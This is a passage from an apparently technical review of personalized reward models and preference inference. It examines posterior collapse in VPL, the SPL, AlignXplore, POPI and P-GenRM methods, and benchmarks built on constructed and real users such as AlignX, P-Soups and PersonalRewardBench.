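The second check reverses every choice in a user's context examples to create an artificial user with the opposite tastes. On Pets, this flipped the sign of the encoder's means with the 3B model and left the spreads almost unchanged. With the 8B model, neither the means nor the spreads changed, which indicates collapse. This is hard to reconcile with VPL's 75.33% on Pets, since a fully collapsed model should do no better than the pooled model's 60.74%.

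In the third check, Kim and Kim replaced the inferred z with random noise from the prior. In the collapsed runs, this barely changed the probability that the reward model gave to the user's choice.

Results on two types of user show that active units are not enough to establish that the hidden variable describes the user. With the 3B model, the share of active units was 0% at the lowest β, 88% at the middle one and 14% at the highest, but accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.4%. Kim and Kim's plots of the latent space show both types of user mixed together in one cluster. A number in the hidden variable can vary for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences, such as whether the context examples are about cooking or programming. Reversing the choices is a better check because the text stays the same.

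*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the term "posterior collapse" differently, for a failure on two simulated robot tasks in which VPL's encoder began to return invalid values instead of numbers. That is a numerical breakdown, whereas an encoder that has collapsed in the sense used here returns valid numbers that carry no information about the user.

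### Training on reversed choices

SPL uses the reversed choices during training as well as for diagnosis. It makes three changes to VPL:

1. An extra penalty pushes the means for a user and their artificial opposite towards opposite signs, while keeping their spreads alike.
2. Two further steps turn the encoder's Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. Each step multiplies z by a scale and adds a shift. The encoder also produces a summary c of the user's comparisons and a summary c′ of the reversed ones. The shift depends on (c − c′)/2, the part that changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the scale depends on (c + c′)/2, the part that stays the same. If c = (3, 5) and c′ = (−1, 5), these parts are (2, 0) and (1, 5).
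3. The reward model uses z to rescale and shift its representation of the response, so the influence of z can vary from user to user. VPL simply appends z to that representation.

With four user types, SPL beat the pooled model by 4.5 points using the 3B model, with 82% of the units active, and by 4.8 points using the 8B model, with 96% active. With two user types, it gained only about one point.

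The flexible distribution contributed the most. With the 8B model on four types, it raised accuracy to 59.10% on its own and to about 62.1% when combined with either of the other changes. The extra penalty alone left accuracy at 57.18%, with no active units. The penalty mattered more with the 3B model, where removing it from the full method reduced accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%, even though 79% of the units remained active.

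SPL needs a fair number of choices from each user. When Kim and Kim gave SPL only two to four context examples instead of up to eight, it scored 58.12% on four types with the 3B model, about one point above the pooled model.

### Why the scores differ

The original tests and the repeat differ most visibly in their data. Kim and Kim's four-type training set has 111,272 samples, exactly twice as many as their two-type set, as one would expect if every type judged the same pairs. Removing pairs on which the types agree would normally leave a different number of samples per type in the two sets, as it did in the original. Kim and Kim don't mention removing such pairs.

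The pooled model's 62% on two types also suggests that they kept the agreed pairs. If both types judged the same pairs, a pooled model could reach that score only if the types agreed on at least a quarter of them. A high pooled score doesn't prove this, though. Nam and colleagues say they removed agreed pairs, and their pooled model still scored 58.8% on two types, perhaps because their data were unbalanced.

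Pairs on which all user types agree make collapse more likely. They let the reward model improve without using z, and as context examples they give no information about the user's type. They also limit how much any personalized method can improve on the pooled model.

Other differences seem less important. The original UltraFeedback experiments set β to 0, so no penalty pulled the encoder towards the prior, although the reward model could still ignore z. Kim and Kim did not test this setting, but a hundredfold change in β barely affected their accuracy. They drew context examples from a pool of 16, as Poddar and colleagues had done with Llama 2, so pool size is also an unlikely cause. The original success with Llama 2 7B suggests that model size alone is not the cause either.

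A second repeat suggests that the data filter is not the whole explanation. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the published code for VPL and SPL with two smaller models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their two-type dataset has about 4,200 samples per type, close to the original number, and a pool of 100 questions. Their pooled model scored about 50%, as it should if the types always disagree. The table gives averages over three runs, with four context examples per prediction. P-TTT is the paper's own method.

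| Method | Two types, Qwen | Two types, Llama | Four types, Qwen | Four types, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.88% | 49.92% | 58.35% | 58.47% |
| VPL | 50.16% | 50.24% | 57.73% | 58.57% |
| SPL | 52.68% | 50.60% | 58.80% | 59.20% |
| P-TTT | 75.40% | 74.48% | 64.00% | 64.60% |

VPL again failed to beat the pooled model meaningfully, and SPL barely did. SPL's gains in Kim and Kim's experiments may therefore depend on larger models, more context examples or details of the training. Wang and colleagues did not report active units, so it is unclear whether the latent variables collapsed or varied without helping.

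P-TTT's results show that four context examples contained enough information to do much better. For each comparison, P-TTT adjusts a small set of the reward model's weights to raise the scores of responses similar to the chosen one and lower the scores of responses similar to the rejected one. Reversing all the choices exactly reverses the adjustment, so the adjustment must depend on which answers the user preferred.

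Poddar, Wan and colleagues released their datasets and trained models in *vpl_llm*. Other researchers could use these to confirm the original scores, then narrow down the cause by changing the data, the language model and the number of context examples one at a time.

A reward model that reads the comparisons as text can also fail to use the choices. Wang and colleagues trained such models on the same data. On two types, the Qwen version correctly predicted 97.06% of the training pairs but only 53.33% of the test pairs. The researchers then reversed context choices where this should have reversed the prediction. Averaged over both models and three datasets, the predictions changed in only 14% of cases, compared with 78% for P-TTT. The models did use the context, since removing it reduced Qwen's training accuracy to 48.44%, but they apparently relied on shortcuts such as which questions appeared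 in it.

### From constructed types to people

Tests with constructed users give a method favourable conditions, because the users always follow their rules and the training data contain many examples of every rule. If a method cannot distinguish two types of constructed user, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better with real people.

Success in these tests is weaker evidence about real users. VPL's training data included every type of user in the UltraFeedback tests, and only the prompts were new. In Barreto and colleagues' terms, this is closer to intra-user than to inter-user generalisation, even though each sample nominally represents a different user. The number of samples can also be misleading, since Kim and Kim's 111,272 training samples represent only four distinct sets of preferences.

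The researchers also decided in advance what users disagree about and how often. An "honesty" user prefers whatever GPT-4 rated as more honest, so VPL may be learning GPT-4's rating habits instead of anything people value. The data don't show how many people would put honesty ahead of helpfulness, or whether they would do so on every subject.

Reversing a quarter of the answers makes constructed users less consistent, but the reversals affect clear and close choices alike, whereas the people retested in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their answers more often when the choice was close. Poddar and colleagues built artificial users because no large dataset of realistic, diverse preferences existed, and they called testing on such data an important next step.

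## Prompting and latent-variable models on the same constructed users

In 2025, AlignXplore's developers tested VPL and several prompting methods on the same two sets of constructed users. VPL did badly, as did LMInductReason, the prompting loop that proposes rules, tests them and refines them. The developers took this to suggest that neither prompting nor latent variables are adequate for inferring preferences. Their other results don't support such a broad conclusion, and some of the low scores are due more to the model that judged the responses than to the methods.

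### How the users were constructed

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, describe how they built AlignX, the first set. It contains about 1.3 million examples, 93% of them made from Reddit posts. Its 90 dimensions of preference include personality traits such as agreeableness, needs such as order and independence, qualities of a text such as honesty, and interests such as cars and parenting. Constructing a user takes three steps:

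1. Qwen2.5-14B reads the replies to a post and rates each one on every dimension, using three levels.
2. A program sorts the replies into three clusters with similar ratings, draws two replies from different clusters and labels one as preferred. The difference in ratings defines the preference. If the preferred reply shows less agreeableness than the other, the user prefers low agreeableness.
3. The program searches other posts for pairs with a similar contrast. It keeps 16 pairs whose majority agrees with the first pair on at least one dimension.

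In the tests, a method gets four of the 16 pairs and has to predict the choice in the first pair. Each user is a collection of similar contrasts between replies that different people wrote, not a record of choices anyone on Reddit made. Some of the four context examples may suggest the wrong preference, because only a majority of the 16 pairs has to agree.

Li and colleagues had four people label the preferences in 500 examples. Qwen's labels matched their consensus 85.1% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 90.4% of the time. The labels therefore describe the replies fairly well, but this doesn't show that any real person has those preferences.

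P-Soups, the second set, covers three dimensions: expertise, informativeness and style. Each has about 300 test cases in which the user wants more of the quality and 300 in which the user wants less. The four context examples always share the dimension and direction of the test pair, so P-Soups has only six kinds of user. AlignXplore was not trained on these three dimensions, but they are not entirely new to it because AlignX includes related ones, such as complexity and a concise or detailed style of communication.

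### Prompting works with stronger models

The table shows preference accuracy on 3,000 AlignX cases and about 600 cases for each P-Soups dimension. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, read each description and chose between the two responses. VPL scores responses with its own reward model and does not write descriptions.

| Source of information about the user | AlignX | P-Soups: informativeness | P-Soups: style | P-Soups: expertise |
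|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.37% | 45.85% | 17.00% | 36.00% |
| Raw context examples | 50.33% | 41.03% | 37.33% | 36.00% |
| LMInductReason | 51.80% | 44.35% | 27.50% | 38.17% |
| VPL | 51.20% | 43.69% | 47.17% | 52.67% |
| PBA (fixed list of dimensions) | 62.77% | 53.65% | 31.33% | 50.50% |
| Description by Qwen2.5-7B | 56.33% | 53.82% | 59.00% | 65.17% |
| Description by GPT-4 | 66.10% | 53.82% | 73.33% | 71.83% |
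| Description by QwQ-32B | 65.70% | 58.14% | 72.17% | 71.50% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.47% | 55.48% | 79.66% | 76.17% |
| Description by AlignXplore (7B) | 65.33% | 54.32% | 69.67% | 63.83% |
| The user's true preference | 64.63% | 68.94% | 84.50% | 90.17% |

These scores come from a version of the study that reports an average gain of 11.05 points over the untrained model. A later version's abstract gives 15.49 points, so the developers have probably revised some of the figures.

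With 3,000 cases, random guessing would score between about 48.2% and 51.8% in 95% of tests. None of the first four AlignX scores is clearly outside that range. Except on style, LMInductReason's scores are also close to those of a judge with no information, so its rules rarely changed the judge's choice.

GPT-4, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were also only prompted, without training on this task. On AlignX, GPT-4 and QwQ-32B did about as well as AlignXplore, and DeepSeek-R1 beat it by five points. Averaged over the three P-Soups dimensions, all three scored between 66.3% and 70.4%, above AlignXplore's 62.6%. The test shows that one elaborate prompting method failed and that prompting a 7B model works poorly, but not that prompting in general is inadequate.

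DeepSeek-R1's lead on AlignX is uncertain because, in the later tests by Liu and colleagues, its descriptions did slightly worse than AlignXplore's with the same judge and better only with GPT-OSS-20B. Training evidently let AlignXplore, a 7B model, catch up with much larger models, at least on data like its training data.

AlignXplore's developers also argued that a model has to put the preference into words, because Qwen2.5-7B scored no better with raw examples than with no information. This may only reflect that model's limits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the newer Qwen3-8B scored 59.6% on AlignX from raw examples, and a version they fine-tuned to predict choices directly from the examples scored 66.3%.

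When trained on the same supervised data, models were about as accurate with descriptions as with raw examples. AlignXplore+ scored 65.0% after its imitation stage and 75.0% after reinforcement learning. The advantage of descriptions in these tests therefore came with reinforcement learning, which the model that read raw examples did not receive.

### When guessing would do better

Without any information about the user, the judge scored 17.00% on style, far below the 50% expected by chance. A consistent bias toward one style cannot explain this, because a judge that always chose the response with more of some quality would be right for users who want more of it and wrong for users who want less, averaging 50%.

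The judge was right in 102 of 600 cases. Even if all 102 involved users who wanted more of the quality, it would have been right for only 34% of them and for none of the others. It must therefore have picked the wrong response more often than not for both groups. Perhaps the preferred responses shared some other trait, such as length, that counted against them. The order of the responses in the prompt could also be responsible, since a judge that tends to pick the second response will score below 50% if the preferred one usually comes first.

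Whatever the cause, a score of 17% indicates that the judge has a strong leaning, since always choosing the opposite of what it chose would have scored 83%. This leaning also makes improvements on P-Soups hard to interpret, because a description can raise the score from 17% towards 50% just by weakening the leaning, without conveying anything about the user. VPL scores 20 points higher than LMInductReason on style, but neither beats guessing.

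The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, with DeepSeek-R1's descriptions scoring higher on AlignX than the users' true preferences. A weak judge cannot make full use of the true preference, which the developers call "golden", so its score is not an upper limit on accuracy. When DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, true preferences scored five points higher than its own descriptions. A description might also include something useful that the true preference leaves out, since the context examples in AlignX resemble the test pair in many ways.

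### Reversing every choice

AlignXplore's developers also reversed all the choices, both in the context examples and in the pairs to be predicted. A method that follows the user's choices should do about as well as before. If a method ignores them and always picks the same response from a pair, its right and wrong answers swap, so a score of 60% becomes 40%. Any such method averages 50% across the two tests, so the average is a better measure than either score alone of how much a method uses the choices.

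| Text given to Qwen2.5-7B | AlignX: original | AlignX: reversed | AlignX: average | P-Soups: original | P-Soups: reversed | P-Soups: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw context examples | 50.3% | 48.7% | 49.5% | 38.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| Description by Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 59.3% | 68.3% | 63.8% |
| Description by AlignXplore before training | 57.6% | 53.4% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
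| Description by AlignXplore | 65.3% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 62.6% | 71.3% | 66.9% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | 61.5% | 66.0% | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| True preference | 64.6% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 67.4% | 74.3% |

On AlignX, Qwen2.5-7B's descriptions beat guessing by 6.3 points in the original test but by only 1.8 points on average, so most of the original gain came from a bias that happened to suit the data. AlignXplore's average of 63.7% shows that its descriptions depend on what the user chose. DeepSeek-R1 still leads, but its margin on AlignX falls from about five points to two. On P-Soups, AlignXplore leads the prompted Qwen2.5-7B by only about three points.

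The low score with raw examples on P-Soups remains unexplained. If the judge had simply been biased against a feature the preferred responses shared, reversing the choices would have raised the score from 38% to about 62%, but it was 37%. Either the examples made the judge more likely to choose the wrong response, or the low scores came from something that changed with the reversal, such as the order of the responses.

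Li and colleagues ran a similar test using the probabilities that a model assigns to the two responses, so the responses never appeared side by side. Given raw examples, Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a model with a fixed leaning. It scored 34.6% on P-Soups before the reversal and 64.3% after it, and switched to the other response in only 5.3% of cases. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on AlignX to use such examples scored 76.5% before and 79.5% after, and switched in 60.0% of cases.

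### A fixed list of preferences

Li and colleagues' own method, preference-bridged alignment (PBA), describes each user in terms of the 90 AlignX dimensions. Qwen2.5-14B labels each of the user's past choices as positive, negative or neutral on every dimension. PBA scores these labels as 1, 0 and 0.5 and averages them for each dimension. If a user's four choices are positive, positive, neutral and positive for independence, the average is 0.875. An average above an upper threshold becomes a positive preference, and one below a lower threshold becomes a negative one. Fixed rules then turn these preferences into a text such as "low agreeableness, likes parenting", which a trained Llama 3.1 8B model uses to write responses.

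In the AlignXplore comparison, PBA scored 62.8% on AlignX but averaged 45.2% on P-Soups. The developers concluded that PBA does not generalise well, which is plausible because a fixed list of preferences cannot represent one that it doesn't contain.

But Li and colleagues got a very different result on P-Soups, also with four context examples per case. PBA scored 84.5% on expertise, 66.1% on informativeness and 79.2% on style, an average of 76.6%. It still scored 73.0% when the choices were reversed. They tested whether PBA's text and training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the original Llama model. The AlignXplore comparison instead used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, so PBA's low scores there may come from this judge, whose leaning was strongest on style, where PBA did worst. According to Li and colleagues, the P-Soups preferences can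 also be expressed as combinations of dimensions on the list.

PBA's main weakness seems to be finding too many preferences. It detected 87% of the positive preferences and 83% of the negative ones in AlignX, but only 36% of those it called positive and 42% of those it called negative were correct. PBA improves slowly with more examples, reaching 59.3% on AlignX with 16 past comparisons per user.

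When Li and colleagues gave PBA the true preferences, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, and they concluded that inferring the preference is the main bottleneck. However, these "true" preferences come from the ratings of the two responses in the test pair, so they reveal, for example, that the preferred response is the more agreeable one. No method could recover all of this from a user's other choices, so the increase overstates how much better inference could help.

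### Does the result count against latent variables?

VPL scores 51.2% on AlignX, about what a pooled reward model would score on users whose preferences point in both directions equally often. This could be a sign of posterior collapse. The published reversal results might have helped settle the question, but they do not include VPL.

Li and colleagues also tested VPL after training it on 91,918 AlignX examples, 7% of the full dataset. It scored 45.5% on P-Soups and 46.8% on the four-type UltraFeedback data. Poddar and colleagues had reached 61.5% on the same UltraFeedback data with GPT-2.

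The training data are a likely reason for the difference, since Poddar and colleagues trained VPL directly on UltraFeedback. Only about 5% of AlignX comes from UltraFeedback, and its 1.3 million examples contain 1.2 million distinct combinations of preferences. Almost every user is therefore unique, and VPL's encoder has to learn 90 dimensions of preference from users it sees only once. Real people also differ in many ways, so the failure is relevant to them, but it concerns only one latent-variable method, trained in one way.

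Other latent-variable methods did better in a second direct comparison, which Chen and colleagues ran in their work on POPI. They adapted LoRe and PAL, which normally produce reward models, to feed a learned code for each user into a language model that generates responses. All methods used Llama 3.2 3B and trained the generator on the same kind of objective. The table shows how often each method shifted the response probabilities towards the preferred response, compared with the original model, for users who had not appeared in training.

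| What the trained generator receives | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description by an untrained model | 61.6% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| LoRe's code for the user | 63.3% | 83.5% | 66.8% |
| PAL's code for the user (better of two versions) | 64.8% | 92.5% | 66.9% |
| Raw comparisons | 73.9% | 95.1% | 65.3% |
| POPI's description | 80.1% | 95.8% | 72.4% |

LoRe and PAL did at least as well as untrained descriptions on all three datasets, and PAL beat those descriptions by 15 points on Review. POPI's trained descriptions did best on every dataset, although raw comparisons came within a point of them on Review.

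The ranking changes somewhat when GPT-4o judges the responses the models write. On Roleplay, it chose the personalised response over the original model's 65.3% of the time with LoRe, 53.5% with untrained descriptions and 33.0% with the version of PAL in the table. So two latent-variable methods with nearly equal accuracy, LoRe and PAL, can have very different effects on what a model writes. Chen and colleagues ran each method once and developed POPI themselves, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

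### POPI on AlignX

POPI was much less successful on AlignX, where Chen and colleagues tested it on 3,716 cases. For each user, AlignX provides comparisons, replies the user supposedly wrote, and a short written portrait. The next table uses the same measure as the last one, and its margin of error is at most 1.6 points.

| Information about the user | POPI, original generator | POPI, trained generator | Raw information, trained generator |
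|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 50.2% | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| The user's own replies | 50.9% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| Written portrait | 60.4% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

Descriptions that POPI inferred from comparisons had no detectable effect with the original generator. Training the generator helped a little, but the raw comparisons then worked better than POPI's descriptions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the describer, which trains with the original generator, may leave out details that only a trained generator could use.

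The high scores for written portraits are weak evidence of how well a model infers preferences. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write each portrait by comparing the preferred and rejected responses in the test pair, so the portrait contains strong hints about the answer. AlignX results that mix portraits with other information have the same problem. Li and colleagues' model that reads everything directly scored 75.2% when given all three kinds of information and 58.5% when given comparisons alone.

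AlignXplore's 65.3% and POPI's 50.2% both come from descriptions based on AlignX comparisons, but they are measured differently. AlignXplore's score is the accuracy of a judge that sees both responses, while POPI's is based on response probabilities. AlignXplore's descriptions also did no better than guessing when measured by response probabilities, so the two studies agree more than these scores suggest.

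A description that scores near 50% on response probabilities may still be useful for writing responses. AlignXplore's developers had GPT-4 compare responses in 400 AlignX cases, with the user's true preferences in its prompt. GPT-4 favoured responses based on AlignXplore's descriptions over those based on the untrained model's descriptions 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not run such a test on AlignX.

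The two describers also differ in size and training. POPI's has 3 billion weights, less than half as many as AlignXplore's, and it trained on about 92,000 examples with all three kinds of information. Since portraits reveal so much about the answer, they may have provided most of the useful reward, leaving little for learning from comparisons. AlignXplore's trained on fewer than 11,000 examples, but they all consisted of comparisons.

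Chen and colleagues also replaced the four comparisons with labels on AlignX's 90 dimensions, derived from those comparisons by AlignX's annotation method. With a trained generator, POPI's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.7%. The comparisons therefore contained information about the user that POPI's describer had failed to extract from them directly.

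## Predicting the recorded choices of real people

When researchers study real people, they can observe only the choices, which reflect habit and carelessness as well as taste. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from such choices and published it with SynthesizeMe in June 2025. They used it to compare prompting methods, latent-variable methods and a pooled reward model. The pooled model did best, although it gets no information about the user.

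### Selecting users and pairs

The benchmark draws on two sources, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena supplied 33,000 conversations by 13,383 people, who asked whatever they liked. PRISM participants held up to six conversations each. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), these took place in November and December 2023, so the answers come from models of that time.

PRISM participants first rated answers from up to four models to a prompt they wrote. They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two of its answers at each turn, so many PRISM pairs compare two answers from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that the models were also told to stay under 50 words. Their answers therefore differ less in length than the two in the running example. Ryan and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and dropped those in which the two ratings differed by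 less than 10%.

They then applied three filters:

1. They kept only users with at least five pairs, which removed more than 10,000 people from Chatbot Arena.
2. GPT-4o-mini decided whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. A request for book recommendations passes this test, and "What is 2+2?" does not. The filter was right 83% of the time, judged against labels that the researchers had assigned by hand.
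3. Five language models judged each remaining pair in both orders. The researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

This left 131 Chatbot Arena users with 1,338 pairs and 723 PRISM users with 16,705 pairs. Ryan and colleagues split them by user, with about 40% for training, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing. There are 89 test users on Chatbot Arena and 378 on PRISM. A method can use the first 70% of a test user's pairs as context and must predict the last 30%.

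The third filter is meant to keep only pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. But language models may also disagree because two answers are about equally good, in which case the user's choice may be nearly random. Only one person judged each pair, so the data can't distinguish taste from chance.

The filter also lowers the scores of LLM judges, because it removes pairs that are easy for such judges. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five models in the filter and later one of the judges tested. A judge that scores near 50% on this benchmark may do much better on ordinary pairs.

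### The main comparison

The table gives preference accuracy using Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals. The "memory" judge imitates ChatGPT's memory by reading a running list of facts about the user. GPO (Group Preference Optimization) trains a small network to predict a choice from embeddings of the user's earlier comparisons.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, nothing about the user | 53.70% ± 4.05 | 52.80% ± 1.24 |
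| LLM judge with demographics | not available | 54.06% ± 1.24 |
| LLM judge with memory | 58.10% ± 4.05 | 54.17% ± 1.24 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.62% ± 3.96 | 55.24% ± 1.25 |
| GPO | 56.69% ± 4.05 | 56.48% ± 1.24 |
| VPL | 54.93% ± 5.71 | 58.23% ± 1.75 |
| PAL | 56.69% ± 5.81 | 54.23% ± 1.73 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.31% ± 5.46 | 64.29% ± 1.73 |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 67.25% ± 5.46 | 63.11% ± 1.70 |
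| Pooled reward model with personas and examples | 69.72% ± 5.28 | 62.74% ± 1.73 |

SynthesizeMe beat VPL on Chatbot Arena but lost to it on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena result is weaker. The scores there all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 284 or 568, so the test apparently contains 284 comparisons, some of them judged in both orders. SynthesizeMe's 6.7-point lead would then amount to 19 comparisons, and the intervals overlap. The PRISM intervals fit a test of roughly 3,000 comparisons, which makes VPL's three-point lead more credible, but they are probably too narrow because several of a participant's pairs can come from the same question.

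The ranking also depends on the language model. With Llama 3.2 3B, VPL was ahead on both datasets, by about two points on Chatbot Arena and six on PRISM. SynthesizeMe does better with a stronger judge, and its best version reached 57.76% on PRISM with Llama 3.3 70B. Ryan and colleagues lacked the hardware to train VPL at that size. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later ran both methods with Llama 3.1 70B in *P-GenRM*. SynthesizeMe scored 63.14% on Chatbot Arena and 58.19% on PRISM, against 59.02% and 59.70% for VPL. Both differences are within the margin of error.

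VPL scored 58% on PRISM, but its latent variable z may have contributed nothing to that score. The reward model learns from other people's choices, so it could predict better than chance while ignoring z, as the collapsed models did with constructed users. Reversing the context choices revealed the problem in those models, and the same test would show whether VPL uses z on PRISM.

### Why the pooled model did better

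The pooled reward model trained on far more data than VPL, PAL and GPO. It used the unfiltered datasets except for the test users' held-out comparisons, which left 23,025 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. These three other methods need several comparisons from each user, so they learned from the benchmark's own training users, 23 on Chatbot Arena and 280 on PRISM. If these users were typical, they supplied about 235 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 6,500 on PRISM. SynthesizeMe uses other people's choices only to tune the instruction for writing personas.

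This result shows that many comparisons by strangers were more useful than a few by the user, at least with the methods available in 2025. It doesn't isolate the value of knowing the user. Personal methods also have a practical disadvantage, because most people on a public site vote only once or twice. Unlike a pooled model, a method that needs a history can't learn from those votes.

Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the pooled model is a fairer test, because the model then learns from the same choices with or without them. Across three sizes of Llama and both datasets, the prompts changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, always within the confidence intervals. One reason may be that too few training examples included a persona. Most users had too few comparisons to generate one, so personas appeared in only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training examples, compared with 59% on PRISM.

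Ryan and colleagues had selected pairs that divided five LLM judges, yet the pooled model, which had no information about the user, correctly predicted users' choices on about two thirds of them. Much of what looked like individual taste was apparently shared by these users but not by the judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar gap in October 2026. A model with a single set of weights for everyone, learned from a few hundred strong preferences, predicted such preferences correctly 72.8% of the time for people outside its training data, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge.

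A pooled model can also pick up some individual differences through the prompt, because users write their own questions. People who ask about database indexes may want different things from people who ask about grief. Kirk and colleagues make this point about the pooled model they trained on PRISM preferences to write answers. In blind conversations with several models, returning PRISM participants preferred this model to one that had a personal profile in its prompt. A version adapted to each participant's own ratings was only marginally better than the pooled one.

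Only some of the remaining third of choices reflect individual differences. Some are noise, and a better pooled model might predict others.

### What a user's history adds

Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's past choices are more useful than demographic details such as age and gender. Their evidence is strongest for the largest model. With Llama 3.3 70B on PRISM, accuracy was 53.89% with demographics, slightly lower than with no user information, and 57.76% with the best SynthesizeMe prompt. With the 8B model, the gap was 1.2 points. With the 3B model, demographics did better, at 54.95% against 52.21%, perhaps because a small model makes little use of a long record of past conversations.

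Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM with different kinds of information about the user. Accuracy was 62.42% with no user information, 63.34% with demographics, and 64.02% with a persona that o3 inferred. The user's own statement of how an AI should behave gave 64.24%, less than two points above the result with no user information. Combining the persona, the statement and the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality raised accuracy to 66.17%.

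On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe's accuracy with the 70B model rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison given as context, from two up to 15. Five were enough to beat the judge without user information. But the group of users also changed, because only those with at least 15 context comparisons could be included in the test with 15, and the median user had seven comparisons in total. If very active users are easier to predict, part of the increase comes from them.

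Whether personas or raw examples matter more depends on the model that reads them:

| What the judge reads (Chatbot Arena) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.70% | 56.69% |
| Persona only | 57.39% | 53.70% |
| Selected examples only | 55.11% | 61.97% |
| Persona and examples | 57.92% | 61.97% |

With the larger model, all the gain came from the examples. The 8B model did slightly better with the persona, although the intervals are wide. It scored highest, at 61.62%, with both the persona and the examples, after the 70B model was used to improve the instruction for writing personas. With constructed users, POPI's descriptions also helped a small model more than a capable one.

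In the persona match test, only the 70B model's personas fitted their own users significantly better than random ones. But these personas, used alone, did not improve the judge's predictions on either dataset. A persona can therefore fit what a user says they want without helping much to predict which answer they will pick.

SynthesizeMe beat the plain judge in 12 of 14 further tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. Both exceptions were on Chatbot Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.25% to 66.73% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 68.13% to 66.37%. These drops come from single runs and amount to three and ten judgements out of 568, so they need no special explanation. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. This would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no information about the user, equalled the fine-tuned pooled model there but scored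 only 56.51% on PRISM.

### P-GenRM

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the first clear improvement over the pooled model on this benchmark. Their P-GenRM is a *generative* reward model, which writes out an evaluation before giving its scores. It reads some of the user's comparisons, writes a description of the user tailored to the current question, and lists weighted criteria.

For the encryption question, the model might weight brevity at 50%, plain wording at 30% and accuracy at 20%. If answer A gets 9, 4 and 8 out of 10, its score is 4.5 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 7.3. If answer B gets 5, 9 and 8, it scores 6.8, so the model predicts that the user will choose A. For a question about bereavement, the model could use different criteria for the same user, whereas SynthesizeMe writes one persona for all questions.

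The model is first trained to imitate o3's evaluations that led to the right answer. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 when the model scores the chosen answer higher. An LLM judge adds up to half a point if the evaluation covers what the user said they wanted. The last stage gradually adds harder pairs and rewards only correct predictions.

P-GenRM can also evaluate a pair several times and average the scores. Some of these evaluations can use the preferences of similar users, whom it finds by grouping all users into 50 clusters. The next table gives results with Llama 3.1 8B. Here the ± figures are standard errors over five runs, so 95% intervals would be more than twice as wide.

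| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.12% ± 2.64 | 58.25% ± 0.68 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.07% ± 2.01 | 54.70% ± 0.87 |
| Pooled reward model | 67.21% ± 2.07 | 63.27% ± 0.62 |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.68% ± 1.85 | 65.32% ± 0.56 |
| P-GenRM, 8 evaluations from the user's history | 73.61% ± 1.54 | 65.79% ± 0.68 |
| P-GenRM, 8 evaluations from similar users only | 66.90% ± 1.54 | 57.65% ± 0.86 |
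| P-GenRM, 16 from the user and 8 from similar users | 75.92% ± 1.70 | 68.06% ± 0.69 |

With one evaluation, P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 points on PRISM. These gains may not all come from knowing the user, because P-GenRM also reasons before it scores and learns in training what people in these datasets generally like. Comparing it with a version trained the same way but without user history would show how much the history adds.

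In the row for similar users, P-GenRM received the histories of people with similar tastes instead of the user's own, and its accuracy fell by about seven points on Chatbot Arena and eight on PRISM. P-GenRM therefore does depend on information about the individual. But the drop may overstate how much that information helps, because a model trained to rely on a user's history could do worse with the wrong history than with none.

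Averaging evaluations helps because it removes some of the model's own randomness. With 32 evaluations from the user's history alone, P-GenRM scored 75.59% and 67.65%, almost the same as with the mixture of 24. Using 16 evaluations from similar users instead of eight brought accuracy back down to 72.59% and 64.61%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their evaluation prompt on o3 without training it. Accuracy rose from 64.47% to 69.14% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.34% to 63.87% on PRISM, about level with the pooled 8B model. With SynthesizeMe's prompts, o3 reached 67.73% and 58.49%. This comparison may be uneven, because the newer prompt can also include users' stated wishes, which PRISM records. But the results suggest that the low scores for prompting in 2025 were due in large part to the models used as judges.

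### A right answer that nobody chose

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but measures something else. It starts from 2,830 questions by different users, each with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that deliberately avoids them. The first answer is correct by definition, and no user chose between the two.

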